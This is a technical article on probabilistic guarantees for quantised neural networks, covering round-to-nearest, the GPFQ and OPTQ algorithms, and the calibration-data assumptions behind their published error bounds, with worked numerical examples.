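# Probabilistic guarantees on the outputs of quantised neural networks

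## What quantisation changes, and what a probabilistic guarantee says about it

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the products and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Quantisation replaces the weights, and sometimes the activations, with values from a small fixed set, so that each number takes fewer bits. The quantised network's output therefore differs slightly from the original's. A probabilistic guarantee sets a limit on that difference and allows a small, stated probability of exceeding it.

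Engineers accept the difference because quantisation saves memory and computation. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) reports that going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. Quantisation also saves energy, because a network uses most of its energy to move data and to multiply and add. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) gives file sizes for Clef, a Cloudflare model with 27 billion parameters that picks one option from a fixed list: 54.06 GB with 16-bit weights, 28.73 GB in an 8-bit format and 16.59 GB in a 4-bit one.

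### How a weight is rounded

The allowed values form the alphabet, and the spacing between neighbouring values is the quantisation step, δ. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the alphabet has the 16 values that 4 bits can encode, from −0.8 to 0.7. Round-to-nearest moves each weight independently to the closest allowed value, so 0.234 becomes 0.2. No weight inside the range moves by more than half a step, here 0.05. A weight outside the range is clipped to the nearest end of the range and can move by more than half a step. For example, 0.95 becomes 0.7, an error of 0.25. A larger δ widens the range and reduces clipping, but it increases the rounding errors inside the range. A whole layer can share one δ, or each output channel or small group of weights can have its own, which usually improves accuracy but adds some overhead.

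Theorems often exclude clipping by assuming an infinite alphabet, which contains every whole multiple of δ. *Generalization Behavior of OPTQ and the Role of Regularization* (George and Saab, 2026) uses this assumption to model a range wide enough that no weight reaches its end. For plain round-to-nearest, one can check whether the range is wide enough by looking at the original weights. This is harder to check in advance for an algorithm that adjusts the weights it has not yet quantised, because the adjusted weights may fall outside the original weights' range.

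The same formula rounds weights and activations, but their rounding errors behave differently. *Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the weights' rounding error is constant once training is over, because the weights no longer change. An activation's rounding error changes with every input. Quantising weights saves storage, while quantising activations saves computation and working memory. Activations pose an additional difficulty, since a few outliers can stretch the range that the alphabet must cover.

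If a neuron's weights w are rounded to q, the layer error on an input x to the layer is the difference between the dot products x·w and x·q. This compares the two sets of weights on the same input. In a quantised network, however, the second layer receives a different input than it would in the original network, because rounding the first layer's weights has changed that layer's output. The output error is the difference between the two networks' final outputs on the same original input, so it includes the error accumulated across all the layers.

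Calibration data are the sample of inputs that a quantisation algorithm uses to choose the rounded weights. Round-to-nearest needs no calibration data, but OPTQ, which rounds weights one at a time and adjusts the rest to offset the error, does. The evaluation distribution is the distribution from which the inputs of a test or benchmark are assumed to come. The calibration data need not come from this distribution.

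### One neuron with 4,096 weights

If a neuron has 4,096 weights and each input is either +1 or −1, rounding the weights to the nearest multiple of δ changes each weight by at most δ/2. In the worst case, every weight changes by δ/2 and every error pushes the neuron's weighted sum in the same direction, so the sum is off by 4,096 × δ/2 = 2,048δ.

This worst-case bound is correct but close to useless. If the weights have a typical size of 3δ and the signs of the inputs are random, the neuron's output has a typical size of about 64 × 3δ = 192δ, which is less than a tenth of the bound.

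If the rounding errors are independent and uniform between −δ/2 and δ/2, errors of opposite sign mostly cancel in the sum. Each error has variance δ²/12 and the variances add, so the standard deviation of the sum of 4,096 errors is δ√(4,096/12), or about 18.5δ.

A standard deviation is not yet a bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963 about sums of independent bounded quantities, supplies one. For n independent errors with mean zero, each confined to an interval of width δ, the sum S satisfies

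P(|S| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / (nδ²)).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 and n to 4,096 gives t ≈ 104δ, so with 99% confidence the layer error stays below 104δ, about a twentieth of the worst case.

This improvement comes from the rounding errors being independent with zero mean. They need not be uniformly distributed, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the width of the interval they lie in. That also makes the bound loose. A normal approximation with a standard deviation of 18.5δ would put 99% of the summed errors within about 48δ. If the rounding errors had a mean of 0.05δ instead of zero, and the inputs were all +1, this bias alone would add about 205δ to the sum, twice the bound.

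Numerical analysts make this trade when they bound rounding error in computer arithmetic. Classical bounds on the error of a sum grow in proportion to the number of terms, n. Hallman (2021), in *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums*, derives bounds that grow with √n instead. The simplest of these assumes that rounding errors are independent with mean zero, which he calls useful "if not always realistic". The result is therefore a rule of thumb for ordinary deterministic rounding. It is a theorem without that proviso for stochastic rounding, which chooses randomly between the two neighbouring values in a way that makes the average error zero. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) also warns that the zero-mean assumption may fail in practice.

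Because of the logarithm in Hoeffding's inequality, the bound grows slowly as the allowed failure probability shrinks. To cover 4,096 such neurons at once with a total failure probability of 1%, we divide the 1% among them, which raises the bound from 104δ to about 167δ. Covering all of them on 10,000 inputs chosen before the rounding errors are drawn raises it to about 216δ. The assumption of independence within each sum is a more serious limitation, and a higher confidence level does not make it safer.

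### What the probability is about

The figure of 104δ "with 99% confidence" has no definite meaning until we specify what is random. Three different assumptions about the source of randomness give the same figure for this neuron.

In one case, the input is fixed and the weights are random, with independent rounding errors of mean zero. In another, the weights are fixed and each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each product of rounding error and input then has mean zero and lies in an interval no wider than δ, so the bound is again 104δ, with no assumption about how the rounding errors are distributed. In a third, the weights and the input are both fixed, and stochastic rounding makes an independent random choice for each weight. Each rounding error then takes one of two values δ apart and has mean zero, so the same calculation applies.

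The random-input and random-weight arguments fail in different ways when their assumptions don't hold. If all 4,096 inputs flip sign together, the error has the same size on every draw, so the randomness of the inputs doesn't help. If the weights are random but someone picks the input after seeing the rounding errors, and matches its signs to theirs, the error is around 1,024δ. The bound of 104δ does not apply to an input chosen this way.

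An algorithm that uses calibration data adds a fourth source of randomness, the calibration sample. The table gives the claim that a 99% guarantee supports in each case.

| What is random | What stays fixed | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration sample | Original weights, distribution of inputs | At least 99% of the calibration samples that an engineer might draw lead to a quantised layer within the bound. |
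| Weights | Rounding rule, inputs or their distribution | At least 99% of the weight vectors that the assumed distribution produces stay within the bound after rounding. |
| Rounding | Original weights, calibration data, inputs or their distribution | At least 99% of repeated runs of the rounding program on this network would give a result within the bound. |
| Draw of a test input | Original and quantised network | This quantised network stays within the bound on at least 99% of inputs from the distribution. |

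People reading a benchmark usually have the last row in mind, but much of the theory concerns the other three. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*, report that the explicit error bounds in an earlier line of work all relied on randomness in the data, the weights or the rounding. They prove some bounds for OPTQ that need no randomness, but those bounds limit the error on the calibration data.

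George and Saab use three of the four sources of randomness in one paper. Their main comparison theorem takes the probability over the calibration sample, which must consist of independent draws of bounded length from the same distribution as the new inputs. Their result for OPTQ with stochastic rounding fixes the calibration data and takes the probability over the random rounding alone. It covers any distribution of new inputs with a finite average squared length, including one unlike the calibration data. To show how large the error of round-to-nearest typically is, they draw each weight uniformly from an interval one step wide, centred on zero, so that every weight rounds to zero. This gives a lower bound on the error, but no trained network has weights distributed this way.

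Assuming random weights can also exclude bad cases. *SPFQ* (2023), which analyses a stochastic quantisation algorithm, makes this assumption for its finite-alphabet bound because one can construct weights and activations for which the adjusted weights grow without limit, however close the activations of the original and quantised networks are. The bound then holds for typical draws from the assumed distribution. The theorem does not show whether a particular trained network is typical, which has to be checked empirically.

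A guarantee whose probability is over the calibration sample or the rounding can still apply to test inputs if it bounds an average over them. Both of George and Saab's upper bounds have this form. They bound the average squared layer error on a new input, with a probability taken over the sample or the random rounding. Such a bound also limits individual errors, though only weakly. If the average squared error is at most B, Markov's inequality implies that at most 1% of inputs have an error of 10√B or more.

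### From layer error to test score

A claim about how a quantised model performs on a benchmark needs a chain of five quantities:

calibration error → error on new inputs → output error → changed answers → changed score

Small calibration error does not by itself imply small error on new inputs. Suppose an algorithm tunes a neuron's 4,096 weights on 128 calibration inputs. The weights can then move in at least 3,968 independent directions without changing any calibration output. A new input may well have a component along one of these directions, so the neuron's output on it can change. Inferring small error on new inputs therefore requires a further condition, such as a penalty on moving the weights far or a sample large enough to represent the distribution.

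Deriving the network's output error from the error in one layer requires following that error through every later layer, each of which may shrink or amplify it. The analyses by George and Saab and by Zhang and colleagues treat a single layer, so their bounds do not cover the output error.

Whether an output error changes an answer depends on the answer margin, the gap between the scores of the chosen answer and the runner-up. With scores of 5.0 and 4.4, the margin is 0.6, and the answer stays the same if both scores move by less than 0.3. Zhang and colleagues note that a small average error over all scores does not guarantee this, because one score can still move a long way.

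Answers can also change for reasons that no theorem about rounded weights covers. Blagojevich and Sunderland asked Clef the same 2,400 questions under many conditions. Two 4-bit formats, each compared with 16-bit weights in the same serving software, changed 84 and 136 answers. But moving the unquantised model to different software also changed 13 or 16 answers, and restarting a server with identical settings changed 22 answers from one 4-bit version. A comparison that changes both the software and the weights therefore measures more than the output error defined above.

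If at most 1% of answers change, accuracy cannot move by more than one percentage point, so a bound on changed answers also bounds the change in accuracy. But a steady accuracy implies very little about how many answers changed, because gains and losses cancel. On 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of Clef lost a net six correct answers. It did worse on 436 questions and better on about 430.

Reward models, which score the replies of other models, behave similarly. In one test in *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), rounding a 3-billion-parameter model to 4 bits changed 3.02% of its decisions. Its accuracy fell by 0.34 points, too little to distinguish from chance. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128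 of those 145 the compressed model answered a different set of questions correctly than the original did.

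## Greedy quantisation of one layer when the data are Gaussian

Under round-to-nearest, the errors in a neuron's weights cancel only by chance, but an algorithm with calibration data can choose each rounding so that they cancel. Lybrand and Saab (2020) proposed such an algorithm, greedy path-following quantisation (GPFQ), in *A Greedy Algorithm for Quantizing Neural Networks* and proved a high-probability bound on its calibration error. Their proof assumes that the entries of the calibration data are independent draws from the same Gaussian distribution with mean zero.

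### How GPFQ chooses each weight

Let the m calibration inputs be the rows of a matrix X, with one column for each of the neuron's N weights. Column X_t lists the m values that the weight w_t multiplies. The neuron's outputs on the calibration data are the vector Xw, and we want allowed values q that make Xq close to Xw. Finding the best q is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for thousands of weights. GPFQ instead chooses q in a single pass over the weights, which need not find the best q.

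During the pass it keeps a running error vector u, with one entry per calibration input, which starts at zero. At step t it picks the allowed value that leaves this vector as short as possible. That choice has a simple formula:

q_t = Q(w_t + X_t·u_{t−1} / ‖X_t‖²)

u_t = u_{t−1} + (w_t − q_t) X_t

Here Q is round-to-nearest and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. GPFQ shifts each weight by the amount that would best offset the error so far, then rounds it. After the last weight, u_N equals Xw − Xq, the layer errors on all m calibration inputs.

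In an example with two calibration inputs and the ternary alphabet {−1, 0, 1}, the first weight is 0.4 and its column is (1, 1). The weight rounds to 0, which leaves the error (0.4, 0.4). The second weight is 0.3 and its column is (1, 0.5). GPFQ shifts this weight by 0.6/1.25 = 0.48 and rounds the resulting 0.78 to 1. The error becomes (−0.3, 0.05), with length 0.30. Round-to-nearest would have picked 0 and left the error (0.7, 0.55), with length 0.89. However, GPFQ changes the second weight by 0.7, while round-to-nearest would have changed it by only 0.3.

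GPFQ takes on the order of Nm operations per neuron. Lybrand and Saab compare it with the Gram–Schmidt walk, an algorithm from discrepancy theory (the study of how small signed sums of vectors can be kept). The Gram–Schmidt walk has a similar error guarantee, but to reach a relative error of ε it needs about m³/ε⁶ operations, ignoring logarithms, while GPFQ needs about m²/ε².

In later layers, GPFQ compares the original network's activations multiplied by the original weights with the partly quantised network's activations multiplied by the quantised weights, so it can offset some of the error from earlier layers. The theorems below do not cover this version because they treat a single layer whose input is the same before and after quantisation.

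How well the greedy choice works depends on the columns. If every column is perpendicular to the current error, the shift is always zero, so GPFQ reduces to round-to-nearest, and for columns of length one the error grows like √t. If all the columns are the same vector of length one, the error of the ternary version never exceeds 1/2, however many weights there are. Lybrand and Saab call both cases contrived, but together the cases show why any guarantee needs an assumption about how the columns are distributed.

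### Three theorems and their assumptions

The 2020 theorem covers ternary weights. *Post-Training Quantization for Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Zhang, Zhou and Saab, 2022) gives a different proof that works for any alphabet of the form 0, ±δ, ±2δ, and so on up to a largest value. The paper also covers bounded data and data in Gaussian clusters. In all three theorems, the probability is over the calibration data and the bound is for one neuron.

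| Theorem | Calibration data | Weights | Bound on ‖Xw − Xq‖² | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (Lybrand and Saab) | Independent normal entries, mean 0, variance σ² | Independent of the data; between −1 and 1; all more than a fixed distance from −1, 0 and 1 | A constant times σ²m²(log N)² | At most C·exp(−cm log N), for constants C and c |
| Bounded (Zhang, Zhou and Saab) | Independent columns of length at most r; average squared cosine with every direction at least s² | Fixed; none outside the alphabet's range | r²δ² log N / s² | At most (2 + 1/√(1 − s²)) / N² |
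| Clusters (Zhang, Zhou and Saab) | Equal numbers of inputs from several normal distributions with fixed centres; independent entries of variance σ² around each centre | Fixed; none outside the alphabet's range | 4p·m²κ²δ²σ² log N, for any whole number p ≥ 1 | Of order √(mκ) / N^p |

Some of these conditions are mild. Dividing the weights by their largest absolute value brings them all between −1 and 1. Lybrand and Saab explain that requiring weights to keep a distance from −1, 0 and 1 is an artefact of their proof, and the later proof does not need this condition. Independence of the weights from the data is harder to arrange, because training makes the weights depend on the training set. Lybrand and Saab suggest setting aside part of the training data for calibration.

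The hardest condition to meet is that the columns are independent. Each column holds one input feature, so for images the theorem requires each pixel to be independent of its neighbours.

In the bounded theorem, s² measures how evenly the columns spread over all directions. For any distribution on the full m-dimensional space, s² is at most 1/m, because a column's squared cosines with m perpendicular directions add up to one. Columns of random signs and columns drawn uniformly from a ball both reach this maximum, but even then the factor of m in the bound cannot be avoided with this argument.

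Zhang, Zhou and Saab include clusters because they consider clustered data a reasonable model for activations deep inside a classification network. The factor κ is one plus the square of the ratio of the largest centre coordinate to σ. A single centre coordinate three standard deviations from zero is enough to raise κ from 1 to 10 and make the bound 100 times larger. The features must still be independent within each cluster.

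### Why a large error shrinks

Split the running error into a part along the next column and a part perpendicular to it. The next step cannot change the perpendicular part. It replaces the part along the column with a rounding remainder, which without clipping is at most half a quantisation step times the column's length. By Pythagoras,

‖u_t‖² ≤ (1 − cos²θ_t) ‖u_{t−1}‖² + (δ²/4) ‖X_t‖²,

where θ_t is the angle between the column and the running error. Each step removes a share of the squared error and adds a limited amount. When the error is large, the share removed is on average bigger than the amount added.

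For the neuron with 4,096 weights and inputs of ±1, each column has squared length m, and its squared cosine with the current error averages 1/m. Each step therefore removes a fraction 1/m of the squared error on average and adds at most mδ²/4. These amounts are equal when the squared error is m²δ²/4, and since the error starts at zero, its average square never exceeds that value. With m = 100 calibration inputs, the bound is 2,500δ², which corresponds to a typical error of at most 5δ per input, compared with about 18.5δ for round-to-nearest.

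For a step that clips, Zhang, Zhou and Saab show only that the error does not grow, provided the original weight was within range.

A bound on the average says little about rare large errors. To control those, Zhang, Zhou and Saab apply the same inequality to exp(η‖u_t‖²), which grows very fast with the error. If η is small enough, each step multiplies the average of this quantity by a factor below one and adds a constant, so the average stays bounded over any number of steps. Markov's inequality then gives

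P(‖u_t‖² ≥ α) ≤ (2 + 1/√(1 − s²)) · exp(−2αs² / (r²δ²)).

Setting α to r²δ² log N / s² yields the theorem in the table. Lybrand and Saab's older proof follows the same plan with heavier calculations. They treat the outcomes −1, 0 and 1 separately and show that the error tends to shrink once its square exceeds a threshold of order σ²m²(log N)², which is why their bound has the extra logarithm.

The bounded theorem has explicit constants, so we can evaluate it for this neuron. With 100 calibration inputs and 99% confidence, the root-mean-square error per input is at most about 17δ, slightly below the typical 18.5δ of round-to-nearest. The published theorem fixes a much smaller failure probability, here about 2 in 10 million, which is useful for covering thousands of neurons at once. At that confidence the bound rises to 29δ, and it drops below 18.5δ only with about 40 calibration inputs or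 fewer. For realistic sample sizes, the theorem by itself therefore does not establish that GPFQ beats round-to-nearest, although GPFQ may well do much better than its bound.

### What a rate of m log N / N amounts to

Both papers state their results as relative errors, dividing by the size of the neuron's output. If the weights have a typical size of about one, ‖Xw‖² is of order mN for data with unit variance. The relative squared error is then at most of order

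m log N / N,

with δ treated as a constant. For a fixed number of calibration inputs the bound falls as the neuron gets wider, because the weights then have more room to move without changing any calibration output.

Ignoring constants, the bound on the relative squared error is about 0.20 for N = 4,096 and m = 100. The 2020 theorem, with its extra logarithm, gives about 1.7 for the same neuron. Setting every weight to zero gives a relative squared error of 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative.

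Language models have far more calibration inputs per layer, because every token counts as one. For example, 128 passages of 2,048 tokens give 262,144 inputs. With N still at 4,096, the rate is about 530.

### New inputs, and data in a subspace

With fully Gaussian data, GPFQ has no advantage over round-to-nearest on new inputs, so any improvement is confined to the calibration data. If a new input has independent entries of mean zero and variance σ², as the calibration inputs do in the 2020 theorem, its mean squared layer error is exactly σ²‖w − q‖². Round-to-nearest minimises this error by definition. GPFQ can at best match it, and does worse whenever it moves a weight to a value other than the nearest one, as in the move from 0.3 to 1 above.

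Lybrand and Saab prove a result for new points, but only for random Gaussian points in the span of the calibration inputs. With 100 calibration inputs and 4,096 weights, on average only 2.4% of the squared length of a fresh Gaussian input lies in that span. The result does not constrain the error from the remaining 97.6%.

Even within the span, the stated bound is weak. For inputs scaled to length one, it is of order m^{3/2} log N / √N, which is about 130 for N = 4,096 and m = 100, while the neuron's output is of order 1. At this N, the bound drops below 1 only for three or fewer calibration inputs. Lybrand and Saab describe one step of the argument as "simple yet pessimistic", and a direct calculation gives a much tighter bound. The error on a new point in the span is normally distributed. If the point has the same typical length as the calibration inputs, the standard deviation of the error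 is at most about the root-mean-square calibration error divided by 1 − √(m/N), or 1.2 times the calibration error in this example. GPFQ's gain therefore carries over to new points in the span.

This becomes useful when the data have few dimensions. In the subspace version of the theorem, every calibration input is a combination of the same d vectors, whose entries are independent and Gaussian. The running error then has only d dimensions to move in, so the average squared cosine is 1/d instead of 1/m, and d replaces m throughout. The relative squared error becomes of order

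d log N / N,

whatever the number of calibration inputs. If the 262,144 tokens lay in a 100-dimensional subspace, the rate would be 0.20 again. If they filled all 4,096 dimensions, it would be 8.3, which is still uninformative.

Once the calibration inputs span the subspace, every new input from it is a linear combination of them, so a small calibration error implies a small typical error on new inputs drawn from the same Gaussian model within the subspace. Of the settings in these two papers, this one best supports a claim about an evaluation distribution. The claim holds only for inputs that lie exactly in the subspace. If an input has a component outside it, the neuron's error on that component depends on how far the weights moved, which the theorem does not bound. The d vectors must also be spread randomly over all N features, so low rank alone is not enough. Whether activations in a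 real network come close to this is an empirical question.

Lybrand and Saab also consider using so many calibration inputs that every new input is close to one of them. Without further structure in the data, getting within a distance ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d calibration inputs, or about 10 billion for d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

### The image-classification experiments

GPFQ does well in both papers' tests on trained image classifiers. On CIFAR10, a set of small images in 10 classes, Lybrand and Saab's original network was 89.2% accurate. The best 4-bit version was 88.9% accurate with GPFQ and 84.4% with round-to-nearest. With ternary weights, the accuracies were 74.9% and 14.6%. Lybrand and Saab also made the fully connected layers of VGG16, a larger image network, ternary. On 20,000 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, GPFQ lost 0.65 percentage points of accuracy and round-to-nearest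 lost 1.24.

Zhang, Zhou and Saab quantised all the fully connected and convolutional layers of six ImageNet networks. At 5 bits, accuracy fell by 0.45 to 0.85 points. At 3 bits the losses were larger, for example 4.3 points for ResNet-50.

These experiments test the algorithm but not the theorems. The images are not Gaussian, the networks have many layers, and the reported outcome is classification accuracy, not layer error. Most of the sample sizes are also outside the range where the rate is informative. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Lybrand and Saab used 25,000 calibration images for a first layer with 784 inputs, which puts m log N / N at about 210. In a convolutional layer, N is the number of weights in the kernel, and every image patch counts as a calibration input. A 3 × 3 kernel over 64 channels has 576 weights, so even one patch from each of 2,048 images gives a rate of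 about 23.

In the 2022 experiments, accuracy rose with the number of calibration images, m, and then levelled off, whereas the bound gets steadily worse as m grows. These results are compatible because a larger sample is harder to fit but represents new images better. The bound is therefore a poor guide to how many calibration inputs to use.

Zhang, Zhou and Saab also depart from their main theorems by letting some large weights clip. They set the range from the average, over neurons, of each neuron's largest weight, and tuned it by a small search. A separate result in their appendix bounds the mean squared error in that case by

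(n·r·(k − 1)·q_max + δr/(2s))²,

where n weights lie outside the range, q_max is the largest allowed value and no weight exceeds k times q_max. Because of the trade-off between clipping and rounding error, this bound can be lowest when a few weights clip, which fits their finding that a narrower range sometimes gave better accuracy.

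## From OPTQ's calibration sample to new inputs

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) introduced OPTQ, which after each rounding adjusts all the weights not yet rounded to best cancel the new error on the calibration data. This keeps the calibration error small, so it may understate the error on new inputs. George and Saab prove a bound on the error on new inputs, equal to the calibration error plus a penalty for moving the weights. Unlike the GPFQ theorems, their bound doesn't assume Gaussian data or independent features, but it does require independent calibration inputs and a regularisation parameter λ far larger than usual.

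### Directions missing from the sample

Let r = q − w be the change in a neuron's weights, so that the layer error on an input x has size |x·r|. Averaged over the distribution of inputs, the squared error is rᵀΣr, where Σ is the mean of xxᵀ. In *Provable Post-Training Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues split this average into two parts:

E|x·r|² = ‖Xr‖²/m + rᵀ(Σ − XᵀX/m)r

The first part is the mean squared calibration error, which OPTQ keeps small. The second part depends on how well the sample represents the distribution in the direction of r. If r were fixed before the sample was drawn, the second part would average zero over samples. But OPTQ computes r from the sample, and r tends to lie in directions in which the sample happens to vary little.

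For example, suppose every input has length R and points along one of 4,096 perpendicular axes, all equally likely. After 50,000 draws, there is a 2% chance that at least one axis has never come up. The weights could then move any distance ‖r‖ along that axis without causing any calibration error. On average, one new input in 4,096 would lie along that axis, so the change would add R²‖r‖²/4,096 to the mean squared error.

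Adding a penalty of λ‖r‖²/m to the calibration error closes this gap. The total is at least as large as the hidden error once λ/m reaches R²/4,096, which for 50,000 draws means a λ of about 12R². A small fixed λ is not enough for every distribution.

OPTQ already includes such a penalty. Running it with λ is equivalent to running it without λ on a calibration set with N artificial inputs added, one for each feature. Each has the value √λ in its own feature and zero in all the others. Together they span the input space, so OPTQ can no longer change the weights without causing some error on the enlarged calibration set.

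### The theorem and its proof

George and Saab's theorem has three conditions. The m calibration inputs must be independent draws from the distribution of the new input, no input may be longer than R, and λ must exceed 2R² log(N/ε), where log is the natural logarithm. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε over the calibration sample,

E|x·r|² ≤ (‖Xr‖² + λ‖r‖²) / (m(1 − t)), where t = √(2R² log(N/ε) / λ).

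The inequality holds for every r at once, including one that an algorithm chose using the sample. It is not specific to OPTQ, and it remains true if some weights are clipped. It also covers all the neurons in a layer together, because they share the same inputs, so the failure probability need not be divided among them.

The proof compares the regularised sample matrix (XᵀX + λI)/m with its average over all possible samples, Σ + (λ/m)I. George and Saab rescale both so that the average becomes the identity matrix. They then need to show that the smallest eigenvalue of the rescaled sample matrix S is not much less than 1, so that S is not far below the identity in any direction.

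S is a sum of independent pieces, one from each calibration input, plus a constant part from the penalty. Every eigenvalue of Σ + (λ/m)I is at least λ/m, so the rescaling multiplies an input's squared length by at most m/λ. After division by m, each input's piece is at most R²/λ. George and Saab split the constant part into equal pieces within the same limit. A larger λ makes every piece smaller, so the sum depends less on whether the sample includes a particular input.

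The matrix Chernoff inequality, which they take from Tropp's *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices* (2010), now does for matrices what Hoeffding's inequality does for numbers:

P(smallest eigenvalue of S ≤ 1 − t) ≤ N exp(−t²λ / (2R²)).

Setting the right-hand side to ε gives the value of t in the theorem. The result is useful only if t is below 1, hence the condition on λ. When the smallest eigenvalue exceeds 1 − t, the regularised calibration error in every direction is more than 1 − t times the corresponding average over all samples. That average is at least the error on new inputs, so dividing by 1 − t completes the proof.

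The factor N appears because the bound covers all directions at once. Tropp notes that if the inputs lie in a subspace, its dimension can replace N in bounds of this kind. The gain is modest because the dimension appears only inside a logarithm. At ε = 0.01, the threshold for λ is 25.8R² with 4,096 dimensions and 18.4R² with 100.

The number of calibration inputs, m, does not appear in the condition, but the theorem is informative only when m is large enough to make λ/m small. With 25 inputs or fewer, λ/m would exceed R², and the inequality would already follow from |x·r| ≤ R‖r‖.

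### The usual λ is about 40 times too small

Frantar and colleagues set λ to 1% of the average diagonal entry of XᵀX, or 0.01‖X‖²/N, where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared entries of X (the squared Frobenius norm). They did this to stop numerical errors from corrupting the updates, as they had seen happen in large models.

We can test this default against the theorem without knowing R. Since no calibration input is longer than R, ‖X‖² is at most mR², and the default λ is at most 0.01mR²/N. It can exceed 2R² log(N/ε) only if

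m > 200 N log(N/ε).

For N = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, this means about 10.6 million calibration tokens. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 262,144 tokens in total, about one fortieth as many.

Calibration sets of this size are still common. Zhang, Colbert and colleagues (2025), in *Qronos*, used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens and kept the 1% default when they ran OPTQ. *ScaleSweep* (2026) reports the same sample size and default. *MixFP4* (2026) describes a larger set, with 1,024 samples of 2,048 tokens, but those 2.1 million tokens are only a fifth of the number the theorem requires.

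With 262,144 tokens, the default λ is at most 0.64R², but it needs to be 25.8R². Accepting a higher risk of failure is not enough, because λ must exceed 16.6R² even as ε approaches 1. The figure of 10.6 million tokens is also a best case, in which all inputs have length R. If their mean squared length is R²/10, the default λ is a tenth as large relative to R², and the requirement rises to 106 million tokens.

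The independence condition fails too. Tokens in the same passage depend on one another. Deeper layers add a second source of dependence, because OPTQ computes the next block's inputs by running the calibration text through the blocks it has already quantised. The weights of those blocks depend on the whole calibration set, so even passages drawn independently do not produce independent inputs. Drawing fresh text for each block would remove this second source of dependence.

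OPTQ may still do well on new inputs, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the *Qronos* experiments, the language model Llama 3 8B averaged 74.4% on five reasoning benchmarks before quantisation. With 4-bit weights, it averaged 71.0% under OPTQ and 67.4% under round-to-nearest. OPTQ did better even though the calibration text came from WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *ZeroQuant-V2* (2023) reports that OPTQ's results were not sensitive to λ. These results cover particular models and tests, and the theorem does not explain them.

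### The size of the bound

An engineer could meet the condition by choosing a larger λ. At λ = 8R² log(N/ε), t is 1/2, so the bound is twice the regularised calibration error. For N = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, this λ is about 103R².

For OPTQ, George and Saab bound the regularised calibration error with an identity from Zhang and colleagues' analysis. It expresses the error as a sum over the weights. Each term is a squared rounding error multiplied by the squared length of the part of that weight's data column that the later columns cannot reproduce. Without clipping, a rounding error is at most δ/2. The part that the later columns cannot reproduce is no longer than the whole column, whose squared length includes λ from the artificial inputs. Adding up the terms gives

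(‖Xr‖² + λ‖r‖²)/m ≤ (δ²/4)(‖X‖² + Nλ)/m.

With 262,144 tokens, ‖X‖²/m is at most R² and Nλ/m is about 1.6R². Doubling the right-hand side bounds the mean squared layer error on new inputs by about 1.3δ²R². Tuning λ more finely barely lowers this bound.

For round-to-nearest with independent, uniform rounding errors, the mean squared error is δ²/12 times the mean squared input length, so it is at most δ²R²/12. The OPTQ bound is about 16 times this error even if every input has length R, and about 100 times if the mean squared length is R²/10.

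The neuron with 4,096 weights and inputs of ±1 has R = 64. The OPTQ bound limits its root-mean-square error to at most 73δ, compared with about 18.5δ for round-to-nearest under the independence assumption. The OPTQ bound holds for any fixed weights, so it rules out a typical error close to the worst case of 2,048δ, but it does not show that OPTQ is more accurate than round-to-nearest.

More regular data would tighten the bound by only a limited amount. If the later columns can reproduce most of each earlier column, the terms in the sum shrink, but the artificial inputs keep every term's squared length at λ or more. The best λ is then 4.5R² log(N/ε), and the bound is still at least 0.68δ²R². Getting the bound below δ²R²/12 would take at least 2.1 million tokens, however regular the data.

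After quantising, an engineer can get a somewhat tighter bound by measuring ‖Xr‖² and ‖r‖² and using those values in the theorem, instead of assuming that every rounding error is at its maximum. The measured bound also remains valid if weights have been clipped, unlike the figure of 1.3δ²R².

### A bound for any distribution of new inputs

George and Saab's second result, for stochastic OPTQ (OPTQ with stochastic rounding), does not require the new inputs to resemble the calibration data. It holds for any positive λ and any new input z with a finite mean squared length. Averaged over both the rounding and the new input, the squared layer error is at most

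(δ²/4) · F · E‖z‖², with F ≤ 1 + (largest squared column length of X)/λ.

The proof writes r as a sum with one term per weight. Each term is the weight's random rounding error multiplied by the fixed pattern of changes that OPTQ makes in response. Each error has mean zero whatever the earlier errors were, so the cross terms vanish when we average the square. George and Saab bound the remaining sum of squared terms using the fact that the patterns' effects on the augmented calibration data are perpendicular to one another. For ordinary OPTQ the cross terms need not vanish, so this argument does not apply.

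Plain stochastic rounding, which doesn't adjust the weights and needs no data, has the same bound with F = 1. The factor F therefore bounds the harm that adjusting the weights can do when new inputs differ from the calibration data.

Suppose that the first feature is always ten times the second in the calibration data. If rounding changes the first weight by a, OPTQ with a very small λ changes the second weight by −10a, and the calibration output stays the same. On a new input where the first feature is 0 and the second is 1, that adjustment causes an error of −10a, or 100a² when squared. With λ equal to the first column's squared length, the second weight would change by only about −0.1a, but about 99% of the calibration error from rounding the first weight would remain.

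A larger λ thus protects better against unfamiliar inputs but weakens the weight adjustments that make OPTQ useful. Setting λ to the largest squared column length guarantees that F is at most 2, so the average error is at most twice the limit for plain stochastic rounding. As λ grows further, the adjustments keep shrinking and OPTQ turns into plain rounding, as Zhang and colleagues point out for the ordinary version.

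For weights spread evenly between the allowed values, random rounding has a mean squared rounding error of δ²/6, twice the δ²/12 of round-to-nearest. George and Saab's bound on the average over rounding runs also has to be multiplied by 42 to cover 99% of runs, which gives 10.6 · δ² · F · E‖z‖². With F = 2, that is about 250 times the usual estimate for round-to-nearest.

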